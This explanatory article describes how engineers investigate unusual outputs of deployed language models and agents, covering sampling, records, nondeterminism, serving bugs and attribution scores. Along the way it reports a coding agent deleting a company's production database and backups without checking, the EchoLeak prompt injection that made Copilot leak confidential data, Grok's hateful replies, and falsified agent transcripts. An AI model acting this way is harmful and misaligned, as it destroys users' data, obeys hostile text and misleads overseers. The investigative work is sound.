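# Explaining unusual outputs of deployed AI systems

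## What it means to explain an unusual output

Explaining an unusual output means finding out why a deployed AI system, one that people already use for real work, produced something its operators did not expect. Most of these systems are language models, which write text, and agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them run code, change files or send requests to other computers. Engineers look for explanations after complaints and accidents, and researchers do so to learn how models behave. The work is hard because a model's behavior comes from billions of numbers adjusted automatically during training, rather than from rules that someone wrote down.

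### How a language model produces text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. An unlikely token drawn early can therefore make the rest of the reply unusual too.

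Operators control how random the draws are, mainly through a setting known as the temperature. The model gives each token *i* a score *z<sub>i</sub>*, and the software converts the scores into probabilities:

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>* / *T*) / Σ<sub>j</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>* / *T*)

A low temperature *T* concentrates probability on the highest-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. Many systems also exclude the least likely tokens. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the software that serves Claude models keeps only the most likely tokens, up to a cumulative probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers on different runs. Investigators therefore often use a behavior rate, the share of repeated samples from the same input in which the behavior occurs.

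Besides the user's question, the input usually includes a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions from the operator that the user does not see. It also includes the earlier conversation, retrieved documents and tool results. The network passes this text through a stack of layers. At each layer and each position in the text, it computes an activation, which is a list of numbers that encodes information about the text up to that point. People cannot read this information directly from the numbers.

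Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes. In pre-training, the network learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, gives the example of a model completing "to be or not to". If the model confidently predicts "the", its error is large, and the training algorithm adjusts its weights to make "be" more likely. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and with reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score, called the reward, more likely.

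### What counts as an anomaly

An anomaly is an output, or a change in how often an output occurs, that departs from what the system's operators expect for that input. It may be a single odd reply. In August 2025, for example, a few people who asked Claude a question in English may have found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. It may also be a shift in frequency that no single reply reveals, as when the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's replies after a new model launched. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the increase to a reward used in training. Or it may be a harmful act by an agent. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports that on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small car rental software company, with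 one call to the company's cloud provider.

Users report symptoms, and several anomalies can produce the same symptom. In the spring of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the complaints to three unrelated changes. The company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Each change affected different users at different times, so together they looked like one broad, inconsistent decline.

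### Four places where a cause can lie

Take an invented case. A customer of an electricity company asks its chatbot, in English, when the next meter reading is due. The reply comes in Portuguese. The investigators find the following:

- **Serving software.** A week earlier an engineer raised the temperature from 0.3 to 1.
- **Input.** The chatbot's software pastes the customer's account record into the prompt, and the record contains a billing address in Lisbon.
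- **The model's computation.** In the later layers the activations represent Portuguese as the language of the reply, strongly enough to give a Portuguese opening word a probability of 8% at the new temperature.
- **Training.** One batch of example conversations came from Portuguese customers. Somebody had translated the questions into English and left the answers as they were.

Each of these explanations is true. If the only candidates were one Portuguese and one English opening word, the formula above shows that lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 would cut the probability of the Portuguese word from 8% to about 0.03%, so the customer would almost certainly have got English under the old setting. Without the address, or without the bad batch, that probability would have been close to zero even at temperature 1. The explanations are compatible because they describe different steps in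 the same process. Training set the weights, the weights and the input together determined the activations and the scores, and the serving software drew the token.

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews philosophical and psychological research on explanation. It gives the usual test for a cause, which is that the event would not have happened without it. Miller also describes a probabilistic version, in which a cause is something that raises the probability of the event, and this fits better for a system that draws at random. All four findings meet the probabilistic test. Investigators often single out the root cause, the earliest cause whose removal would have prevented the anomaly, and here that is the bad batch.

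Real cases of replies in the wrong language have had causes in all four places. The Thai greeting came from the serving software. On August 25, 2025, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, and reversed the change on September 2. The configuration occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. The causal chain was short, and nobody had to look for a fault in the training or in the users' questions.

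Sampling settings and prompts can contribute to unusual outputs even when the software works as intended. In *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024) named the problem "language confusion" and measured it across 15 languages. High temperatures and complex prompts made it worse, but the differences between models were larger. When the answer was supposed to be in the same language as the question, Llama 3 70B Instruct, an open model from Meta, kept every line in the right language in 46% of its replies, while its successor, Llama 3.1, did so in 99%. Since both versions used the same sampling settings, a gap this large points to differences in training.

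Random sampling only partly explains why a model switches to the wrong language. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) examined Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on text chosen to provoke this error, at positions where a token from the wrong language was among the candidates. That token was the model's top choice 56.74% of the time, and in those cases always taking the likeliest token would not have prevented the switch. A token in the right language was among the top three in 99.29% of cases.

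In *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025) examined the inner layers of Llama 3 8B, which had the opposite problem and tended to answer other languages in English. They checked which tokens each layer favored. English dominated the middle layers even when the reply came out in the right language, but the user's language overtook it in the last few layers only in successful replies. They also replaced only the first wrong-language token with the one a multilingual version of the model would have written, then let the model continue. The share of replies entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%.

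*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) includes a training experiment on a smaller relative of the Chinese reasoning model of that name. The model mixed languages more and more during reinforcement learning. When the developers added a reward for staying in one language, its language consistency held steady, but it did slightly worse on a coding benchmark.

In the case closest to the invented chatbot, early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish or Arabic. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used a tool that turns activations into written descriptions. In five transcripts of this behavior, the descriptions named the eventual language well before the model began writing in it, and often before anything in the prompt could plausibly have suggested it.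 This made the researchers suspect faulty training examples, and they found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not.

### Why this output and not another

If four explanations can all be true, we need a way to tell which one answers the question. Miller reports that most authors on the subject take every why-question to be contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even when they leave the second half unsaid. The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the fact and the alternative that did not happen the foil. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" can mean why she opened the door rather than the window, or why Elizabeth opened it rather than Michael, and the answers differ. An answer can also work for one foil but not another. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) uses the example of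 someone who drank water because he was thirsty. His thirst explains why he drank at all, but not why he drank water rather than tea.

*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) reports Lipton's rule that a good answer cites a cause in the history of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the foil. For the chatbot, the foil determines which of the four findings is relevant. If a neighbor with no Portuguese address asked the same question on the same day and got English, the relevant difference is the address. If the same customer had asked the question many times the month before and always got English, the address is common to both cases, and the relevant difference is the temperature. If an older model gives English on the same prompt with the same settings, the engineers should compare what the two models were trained on. The temperature is a poor explanation of why the text was in Portuguese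 rather than Spanish, since a higher temperature makes every unlikely language more likely.

Comparing an unusual output with a foil, or contrasting case, makes it easier to explain because the investigator needs to find only the difference between the two and can ignore the causes they share. Lipton added that the fact and the foil should have largely similar histories, or there will be too many differences to sort out. In practice, that means comparing the odd reply with a run that differs from it as little as possible.

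Not everyone accepts that all explanations are contrastive. Van Bouwel and Weber, whom Miller cites, hold that some questions are about a plain fact and call for the complete chain of causes. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) notes the doubts of the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who thought that older theories of explanation could handle contrasts without special additions. The dispute matters little for anomalies, because an anomaly departs from what the operators expected, and the expected output can always serve as a foil.

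People who investigate the same incident may have different foils in mind and so answer different questions without realizing it. After the PocketOS deletion, the company's founder, Jer Crane, asked the agent to explain itself. Jacobs (2026) reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* that the agent said it had guessed the deletion would affect only a test environment and had not checked. Crane put more emphasis on the infrastructure, noting that the cloud provider's interface asked for no confirmation, the backups sat on the same volume as the live data, and the access token worked across environments. Both explanations could be correct, because the agent's is about why it deleted something rather than asking first, while Crane's is about why one bad command destroyed the data rather than failing or leaving a usable copy.

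### Faithful and plausible explanations

Whether the agent's account is correct is a separate question. The account is a post-hoc explanation, meaning one produced after the output by a different process from the one that produced the output. The model wrote its confession in a new run, after the database was gone. An engineer's reading of the logs is also post-hoc, so calling an explanation post-hoc does not by itself count against it.

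An explanation is faithful if it names what really caused the output, and plausible if people find it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. The two are easy to confuse. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) makes this distinction for explanations of a model's reasoning process, and researchers have since devised numerical measures of faithfulness. For a deployed system, faithfulness also has to cover causes outside the model, such as a faulty server.

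That approval is weak evidence. The same 2020 paper describes a system in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to produce a text justifying each decision. Training makes the component better at sounding like a person with good reasons, but doesn't tie its text to how the decision was made. A language model that explains itself raises a similar problem. The PocketOS confession reads like a contrite engineer's, but a model trained on human writing could produce such a passage whether or not a guess played any part in the deletion. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) finds that most evaluations of models' self-explanations focus on plausibility, and warns that a doctor who accepts a convincing but unfaithful explanation from a diagnostic system could treat the patient wrongly.

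Technical methods can mislead in the same way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) is named after a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis of the day found brain regions that seemed to respond to human emotions. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. A simple classifier trained on the model's activations for 300 sentences from film reviews still told positive sentences from negative ones better than chance. Someone could have written a persuasive account of how that network represents sentiment. The paper's basic remedy is to run the same method on a randomized network and check whether the original finding is clearly different from the result there.

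In one of the Claude transcripts, the model replied in Russian to an English prompt that mentioned vodka. The reply did not depend on that word. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed it to "champagne", the model still answered in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations had mentioned Russian before "vodka" appeared. The edit does not prove that the word had no influence, because several cues may each have been enough on their own, which *Dead Salmons* discusses as overdetermination. But an investigator who accepted vodka as the cause, as almost anyone would, would have had no reason to open the training data, where the mismatched examples were.

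## Securing the record and reproducing the output

The researchers could swap "vodka" for "champagne" because they had the exact prompt and could rerun the same model. People who investigate a deployed system often have neither. They may have only a complaint, a screenshot and a model that has since changed. Before they can test any cause, they have to notice the anomaly, preserve the record and reproduce the output. They should also rule out faults outside the model, which are usually easier to check than anything inside it.

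### Noticing the anomaly

A modest rise in bad replies may go unnoticed, even though a single bizarre reply attracts attention. When users began to complain about Claude in early August 2025, Anthropic could not at first distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation only late in the month, after the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

Complaints also miss failures that users do not recognize. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI searches for these. Reasoning models acting as "AI judges" read past ChatGPT conversations, where users' settings allow it, and look for places where the user's mood worsens. They then consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, and quote the evidence. Conversations with worsening sentiment were roughly twice as likely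 to contain a violation of the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave.

In one case, a user asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data but didn't make clear whether to remove a few cells or whole rows. ChatGPT assumed whole rows and included no backup. The reply looked harmless until the user came back, annoyed, and reported that all the data was gone.

Sentiment is a useful but crude filter, since it misses users who are happy with a wrong answer. It can also lead to the right conversation by luck, as when the judges flagged a user who seemed distressed, but the real problem was that ChatGPT had polished what looked like a romance scam. More capable judges did better. On a test set labeled by human experts, GPT-5 beat the older models o3 and o1 at finding real problems without false alarms. But a judge that sees only the text of a conversation can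 identify the bad reply but not the part of the system that caused it.

A complaint is more useful when it comes with technical details. In October 2025, OpenAI investigated reports that Codex, its coding agent, had become worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the engineers rebuilt the feedback command so that they could trace a reported conversation through the whole system, down to the hardware that had run the model. They were soon sorting through more than 100 issues a day.

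### Preserving the record

For agents, the record has to cover much more than the conversation. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep the following:

- Activity logs, with every input and output of the model: the system prompt, the user's prompts, web pages and other outside text, the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer or action), and the actions themselves. The logs should also cover the scaffolding, which is the ordinary code that assembles prompts and passes the model's commands to its tools. Each entry needs a time and an identifier.
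- System records: the exact version of the model and the software around it, the temperature, the random seed (the number that fixes the sequence of random draws), and a log of what changed in each new version.
- Tool records: the version of each tool, what the agent tried to do with it, what came back, any errors, how the agent got access, and the state of the tool before, during and after its use.

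Tool results become part of the model's next input, so the user's request alone is enough to repeat only the agent's first step. Ezell and colleagues mention a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it does not see all the error messages in the terminal. From a log of the terminal, it would look as if the agent ignored some of the errors, and an investigator would need a log of the text that reached the model to see that it never received them.

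File snapshots also matter because an agent changes files as it works, so the configuration file on disk after an accident may not be the one the agent read. A replay from the current files would then test a different input. Comparing snapshots from before and after the run also shows what the agent changed, regardless of what it reported. The PocketOS deletion also removed the backups, which is a good reason to keep snapshots where the agent cannot reach them.

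Missing records can prevent investigators from determining a cause. In 2025 researchers found EchoLeak, a flaw that let an email with hidden instructions make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data. Ezell and colleagues could establish from public information that Copilot's filters had missed the instructions, but not whether the model had mistaken them for a user's request or had identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, they wanted the email, the intermediate prompts and the chain of thought, though a chain of thought does not always reflect the reasoning that produced the action.

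Keeping all records indefinitely would be expensive and intrusive. Ezell and colleagues suggest a default retention period that developers can extend when an investigation requires it, with longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe, as when agents help with financial decisions. They cite Anthropic's default of 30 days. That can leave little margin. One of the Claude bugs described below began on August 5, 2025, and the company deployed its fix 30 days later, on September 4. Privacy rules can also block access to existing records. Anthropic says its privacy controls kept engineers from examining the problematic conversations they needed, particularly when users had not submitted them as feedback.

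Records can also be false. Staff of the AI safety organizations METR and Redwood Research found some falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts they examined for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Most of the transcripts were also missing small parts, and the investigators had to reconstruct the times of individual actions. To estimate how much was missing, they randomly drew 100 messages from a separate store of the agents' messages to one another and searched the transcripts for the action that sent each one. They concluded that they had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity.

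### Why the same input can give different outputs

With a good record, the next step is to give the saved input to the same model again. Random sampling can change the reply, but investigators can remove it by setting the temperature to zero, which makes the software always take the token with the highest score. Even then, most commercial services do not give the same reply to the same input every time.

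Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation to rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. If a program adds 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracts 10<sup>20</sup>, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost when the first sum is rounded. If it subtracts 10<sup>20</sup> from 10<sup>20</sup> first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A language model adds up long lists of numbers at every layer, and a different order slightly changes the scores.

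Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, and got exactly the same result each time. This is evidence against a common theory that outputs vary between runs because GPUs do many calculations at once and may add numbers in an order that depends on which calculation finishes first.

The order of additions changes because servers process requests from many users together in batches. The software splits up the sums in whatever way is fastest for the size of the batch, which depends on how many people are using the service at that moment. One person's reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is, even though no information passes between requests.

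These differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly equal scores the model picks, and the text then continues from a different word. The company gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different replies, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

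When the engineers kept the order of the sums the same for every batch size, all 1,000 replies were identical. This slowed processing, and a test job on a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26, even after some optimization. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how SGLang, a program for serving models, adopted the same approach.

Investigators who run the model themselves can therefore get exactly the same reply every time, as long as they also keep the same hardware and software versions. But this may not be the reply they want to explain. If the original came from an ordinary server under heavy load, the repeatable setup may always answer "Queens" when the complaint was about "New York City".

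### How many samples a rare behavior takes

Where exact replay fails, investigators can sample many replies and measure the behavior rate. Suppose the behavior occurs with probability *p* in each reply, independently of the others. The chance that *n* replies contain no example is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To be 95% likely to see at least one, the investigators need this chance to be no more than 5%:

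*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

If an output occurs once in 10,000 replies, it takes 29,956 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Drawing 10,000 samples gives only a 63% chance. The "New York City" reply, which occurs 8 times in 1,000, would take 373 samples to reach 95%.

By the same formula, if *n* replies contain no example, the investigators can say with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/*n*. A hundred normal replies are therefore compatible with a rate of nearly 3%. A service that sends a million replies a day would produce a one-in-10,000 error about 100 times daily, so users may well see it long before the company finds it in its own tests.

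A small model can generate 30,000 short replies quickly. The test job produced 1,000 replies of about 100 tokens each in 26 seconds on one GPU, and at that speed 30,000 would take 13 minutes. For an agent that works for hours on each task, 30,000 runs are usually infeasible, but investigators can restart the agent from the saved state just before the odd step. If they have the model's weights, they can also get the probability of the odd token from the model's scores, without sampling until it appears.

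One reproduction proves that the behavior can happen, but it is a poor measure of how often it does. If an output occurs in one of every 10,000 samples on average, 30,000 samples should produce about three, though one or five would be unremarkable. Showing that an edit to the input changed such a low rate takes far more samples. This also assumes that the test recreates the original conditions. If a faulty server caused the output and engineers have since repaired it, more sampling will not reproduce it.

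### Faults in the serving software

Anthropic eventually traced the complaints of August 2025 to three bugs in the software and servers that run Claude. Starting on August 5, one of them sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests, 0.8% at first, to servers meant for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change in how the company distributed traffic sent many more requests to the wrong servers, and the share peaked at 16% during one hour on August 31. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had many errors while others noticed none. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers.

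The faulty configuration behind the Thai greeting also put Chinese characters into English replies and obvious syntax errors into code. It affected Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 for three days and Sonnet 4 for eight. Anthropic did not report what share of traffic this bug or the remaining one affected.

That last bug was the hardest to find. To save time, the serving software used an approximate method to pick out the most likely tokens. An error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips, sometimes made this method discard the most probable token. A workaround from December 2024 hid the problem until late August, when the engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the underlying cause. The error appeared only at certain batch sizes, and it could come and go depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.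 The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The company confirmed the bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but undid the change there too as a precaution.

Detection was slow partly because each bug produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. The company's standard tests missed the decline, in part because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Complaints jumped on August 29, the day of the traffic change, but nobody immediately connected the two. The natural check would have been to compare the complaints with a dated list of changes, which is why Ezell and colleagues ask for change logs as well as transcripts.

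Automated tools can help find a faulty component, within limits. In *Beyond Microservices*, Scheinert, Becker and colleagues (2026) tested 24 root-cause analysis methods on a system serving a small open model. They injected 120 faults, 30 of each type, by overloading a processor, using up memory, delaying network traffic, or halving a GPU's power limit. Each method then ranked six components by how likely they were to be at fault. The table gives the share of faults for which some of these methods ranked the right component first.

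| Method | Processor | Memory | Network | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSigma (system measurements) | 100% | 70% | 93% | 17% |
| CIRCA (system measurements) | 40% | 80% | 70% | 20% |
| MM-BARO (measurements, logs and request paths) | 13% | 77% | 33% | 10% |
| TraceRCA (request paths only) | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Random choice | 17% | 10% | 30% | 23% |

No method scored above 37% on the GPU fault. The model ran more slowly, but the standard measurements of GPU use stayed the same, so the methods had little evidence to work with. Several also tended to wrongly identify the gateway, the component that receives requests from outside, as the cause, because delays elsewhere make queues build up there.

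Real investigations are harder than this test. Scheinert and colleagues told each method when the fault began and injected only one fault at a time, whereas Anthropic's engineers faced three overlapping faults. All four types of fault in the test also slow the system down or crash part of it. A bug that changes which words the model produces may leave processor load, memory use and response times normal.

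### When there is more than one cause, or no large one

The Codex engineers found no single large fault that could explain the complaints. They removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and compared the raw tokens that reached the model across several months of versions. They found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools, but concluded after further analysis that these did no harm. Tibo reports several smaller problems. Some older hardware performed slightly worse, and accuracy fell when the software repeatedly summarized a long conversation to make room for more. A sampling bug also made the model switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

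The Claude Code complaints of spring 2026 had identifiable causes, but Anthropic's own tests initially failed to reproduce the problems. The bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning appeared only in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Two unrelated experiments also made it harder to reproduce, one by suppressing it in most command-line sessions, and Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause. The new line in the system prompt had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers discovered its effect only when they removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and used a broader set of tests, one of which showed a 3% drop in performance. Anthropic has since promised that more of its staff will use the exact public version of Claude Code. OpenAI had moved all its employees to the public setup of Codex during its own investigation.

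Assuming a single cause can delay an investigation. InfoQ's *OpenAI Fixes 18-Year-Old GNU libunwind Bug by Treating Crash Debugging Like Epidemiology* (2026) describes crashes in a data service behind ChatGPT's search. The engineers spent weeks on the crashes, and every hypothesis had strong evidence against it. They had assumed there was one bug, but there were two. In OpenAI's own account, *Core dump epidemiology*, Bronson (2026) credits an analysis of the crashes as a population. The faults affected a supporting service rather than a model's words, but the method also suits unusual outputs, because a pattern across many reports can separate causes that look alike in any single report.

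### Changed instructions

Sometimes the fault is in the prompt that the operator adds to every request. On May 14, 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) gives the example of a baseball podcast that had asked about a player's statistics. xAI said someone had made an unauthorized change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's prompt review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). Cases like this are among the easiest to solve if the operator keeps dated copies of its prompts.

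The next Grok incident, in July 2025, was less straightforward. The chatbot posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update on the night of July 7 had brought back old instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. The company removed and varied parts of the instructions and identified three passages as responsible. These instructed Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending politically correct people, to reflect the tone and language of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human and keep things engaging. xAI concluded that these passages had led Grok to echo hateful posts in the same thread.

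Elon Musk, who owns xAI, had earlier said that Grok was "too compliant to user prompts". That is hard to reconcile with Engadget's report that some of the Nazi references came without any prompting. xAI's later explanation is consistent with those references if the hateful material was elsewhere in the thread. The statement, as Engadget quotes it, does not include figures for how often the behavior occurred with and without each line, so outsiders cannot tell how much each one contributed. The three passages also do not mention Jews or Hitler. They may explain why Grok changed on July 7, but not why a model with those instructions would go so far, which also depends on its training.

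## Scoring which parts of the input mattered

An attribution score is a number meant to measure how much one part of an input contributed to an output. The part could be a word, a document or one of the three passages in Grok's instructions. Attribution scores are the oldest family of post-hoc explanations, and researchers developed the best-known methods for much simpler systems than today's language models.

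### From unusual data to unusual outputs

"Explaining an anomaly" used to mean explaining a row in a table or a stretch of sensor readings. An anomaly detector compared each data point with the rest and flagged the ones that stood out. *On Predictive Explanation of Data Anomalies* (2021) notes that such points may come from wrong labels, data entry errors, software bugs or something more interesting. The analyst then had to work out which of perhaps hundreds of columns to look at.

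Suppose the sensors on a factory pump show a temperature of 90°C and a flow of zero. Many pumps run hot and many have no flow, but few do both, so a good explanation names only these two readings. *Sequential Feature Explanations for Anomaly Detection* (2015) ranks the features by importance and shows them to an analyst one at a time until the analyst can make a judgment. In *Exathlon* (2020), a benchmark for data recorded over time, an explanation should be a short formula that a person can read. For the pump, that might be "temperature above 80 and flow below 1".

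These methods explain why an input is unusual compared with other inputs. A deployed language model may produce an odd output from an ordinary input, so the explanation has to cover what the model did with the input. A common word in the prompt may cause the whole problem, even when the strangest part of the prompt has no effect on the reply.

### Deletion scores and Shapley values

Another invented chatbot answers an English question in Portuguese. The prompt contains two suspicious phrases, a Lisbon address and a Portuguese phone number. The investigators try every combination. The chance of a Portuguese reply is 0 with neither phrase, and 0.9 with either phrase alone or both together.

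The simplest score comes from deleting one part and measuring the drop. Let *v*(*S*) be the chance of the odd reply when the prompt contains only the parts in the set *S*, and let *N* be the set of all parts. The deletion score of part *i*, also called its leave-one-out score, is:

*s<sub>i</sub>* = *v*(*N*) − *v*(*N* without *i*)

For both the address and the phone number, this is 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case. A user asks when the second season of *Andor* comes out. One document correctly gives April 22, 2025, and another contains a planted instruction to output that date. Deleting either document changes little, because the other is enough to produce the answer.

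Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Imagine adding the parts to the prompt one at a time and noting how much the chance rises as each part arrives. The Shapley value of a part is its average rise over all possible orders. For *n* parts, the formula is:

*φ<sub>i</sub>* = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

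The sum runs over every set *S* that does not contain *i*, and the fraction in front is the share of orders in which exactly those parts come before *i*. The chatbot example has only two orders. The address raises the chance by 0.9 if it comes first and adds nothing if it comes second, so its average is 0.45. The phone number gets 0.45 for the same reason.

Very different models can produce the same Shapley values. The table compares the example with two others in which the chance with both phrases is also 0.9.

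| How the phrases work | Chance with one phrase alone | Deletion score of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 |
| Each adds half | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

The address's deletion score of 0 means that removing it alone would not have prevented the reply. Its Shapley value of 0.45 shows that it still played a part, but removing only the address would not lower the chance of the reply by that amount. To find out that removing both phrases solves the problem, the investigators have to test the pair. The two phrases' Shapley values add up to 0.9, but in a prompt with many parts, the total covers all of them and does not identify this pair.

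Some methods therefore score combinations of parts. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) reports that earlier methods could handle only about 20 parts, while its method can handle about 1,000 by using the fact that few combinations usually matter. On long inputs, it reproduced a model's outputs up to 20% more faithfully than scores for single parts.

The number of runs is a problem even when investigators delete only one passage at a time. For a prompt of 200 passages, deletion scores take 200 runs in addition to the original one. Exact Shapley values would take 2<sup>200</sup> runs, so in practice investigators average over a small random sample of the orders in which passages can be added.

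Most of these methods also measure the probability of the exact reply, because computing it takes only one run of the model. This may differ from the probability of the behavior. If deleting a phrase makes the chatbot answer in differently worded Portuguese, the phrase gets a high score even though the anomaly is still there. Estimating the behavior's probability requires resampling replies, which takes many more runs.

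### LIME and integrated gradients

LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations", approximates the model with a simple formula that holds only near one input. It runs the model on many altered copies of the input and then looks for weights *w* that make this sum as small as possible:

Σ<sub>S</sub> *π*(*S*) [*v*(*S*) − *w*<sub>0</sub> − Σ<sub>i in S</sub> *w<sub>i</sub>*]<sup>2</sup> + *Ω*(*w*)

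The factor *π* gives more importance to copies that resemble the original, and the penalty *Ω* favors explanations that use few parts. Each weight *w<sub>i</sub>* is an attribution score. ContextCite, a version for language models, gives all copies equal importance.

In the chatbot example, with equal importance and no penalty, LIME also gives each phrase 0.45. Its formula predicts a chance of 1.125 when both phrases are present, which is impossible. A large error like this is a sign that the effects of the parts do not simply add up.

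Integrated gradients need access to the inside of the network. A gradient measures how fast the output changes when one input number changes slightly. At the original prompt, the gradient can be close to zero for the same reason that the deletion score is: the other phrase already keeps the chance at its maximum. The method therefore starts from a neutral input *x*′, called the baseline, moves gradually to the real input *x*, and adds up the gradients on the way:

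*IG<sub>i</sub>* = (*x<sub>i</sub>* − *x*′<sub>i</sub>) ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> ∂*f*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x<sub>i</sub>* d*α*

Here *f* is the model's output. For text, the *x<sub>i</sub>* are the numbers the network uses to represent each token. In the example, let *a* and *b* run from 0 (phrase absent) to 1 (phrase present), and suppose the chance in between is 0.9(*a* + *b* − *ab*), which matches all four measured chances. For each phrase, the gradient at the real prompt is then 0 and the integrated gradient is 0.45.

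### Two early tests

The best-known experiments on these methods date from 2018 to 2022 and used image classifiers or small models trained on tabular data. Those models are now outdated, but the methods still use the same formulas.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested methods that highlight the pixels behind an image classifier's decision. They took a network that recognizes objects in photographs and replaced its learned weights with random ones, layer by layer, starting at the output. If a highlighted image reflects what the network has learned, it should change when those weights are replaced. Images from plain gradients did change, but those from two popular variants, guided backpropagation and guided GradCAM, stayed almost the same even with every layer randomized.

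Integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, although the pattern of positive and negative scores no longer matched the original. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, so the shape of the picture remains visible regardless of what the network has learned. Some of the highlighted images looked much like the output of an edge detector, a standard image-processing tool that uses no trained model.

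In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks until they had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels. These networks did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, and a person could easily have mistaken the result for a sensible explanation.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that the result of the randomization test depends on the task. When the images contained two objects and only one determined the label, guided backpropagation highlighted that object and passed the test. A failed test is therefore a reason to distrust a method on that task, but the method may still work on another.

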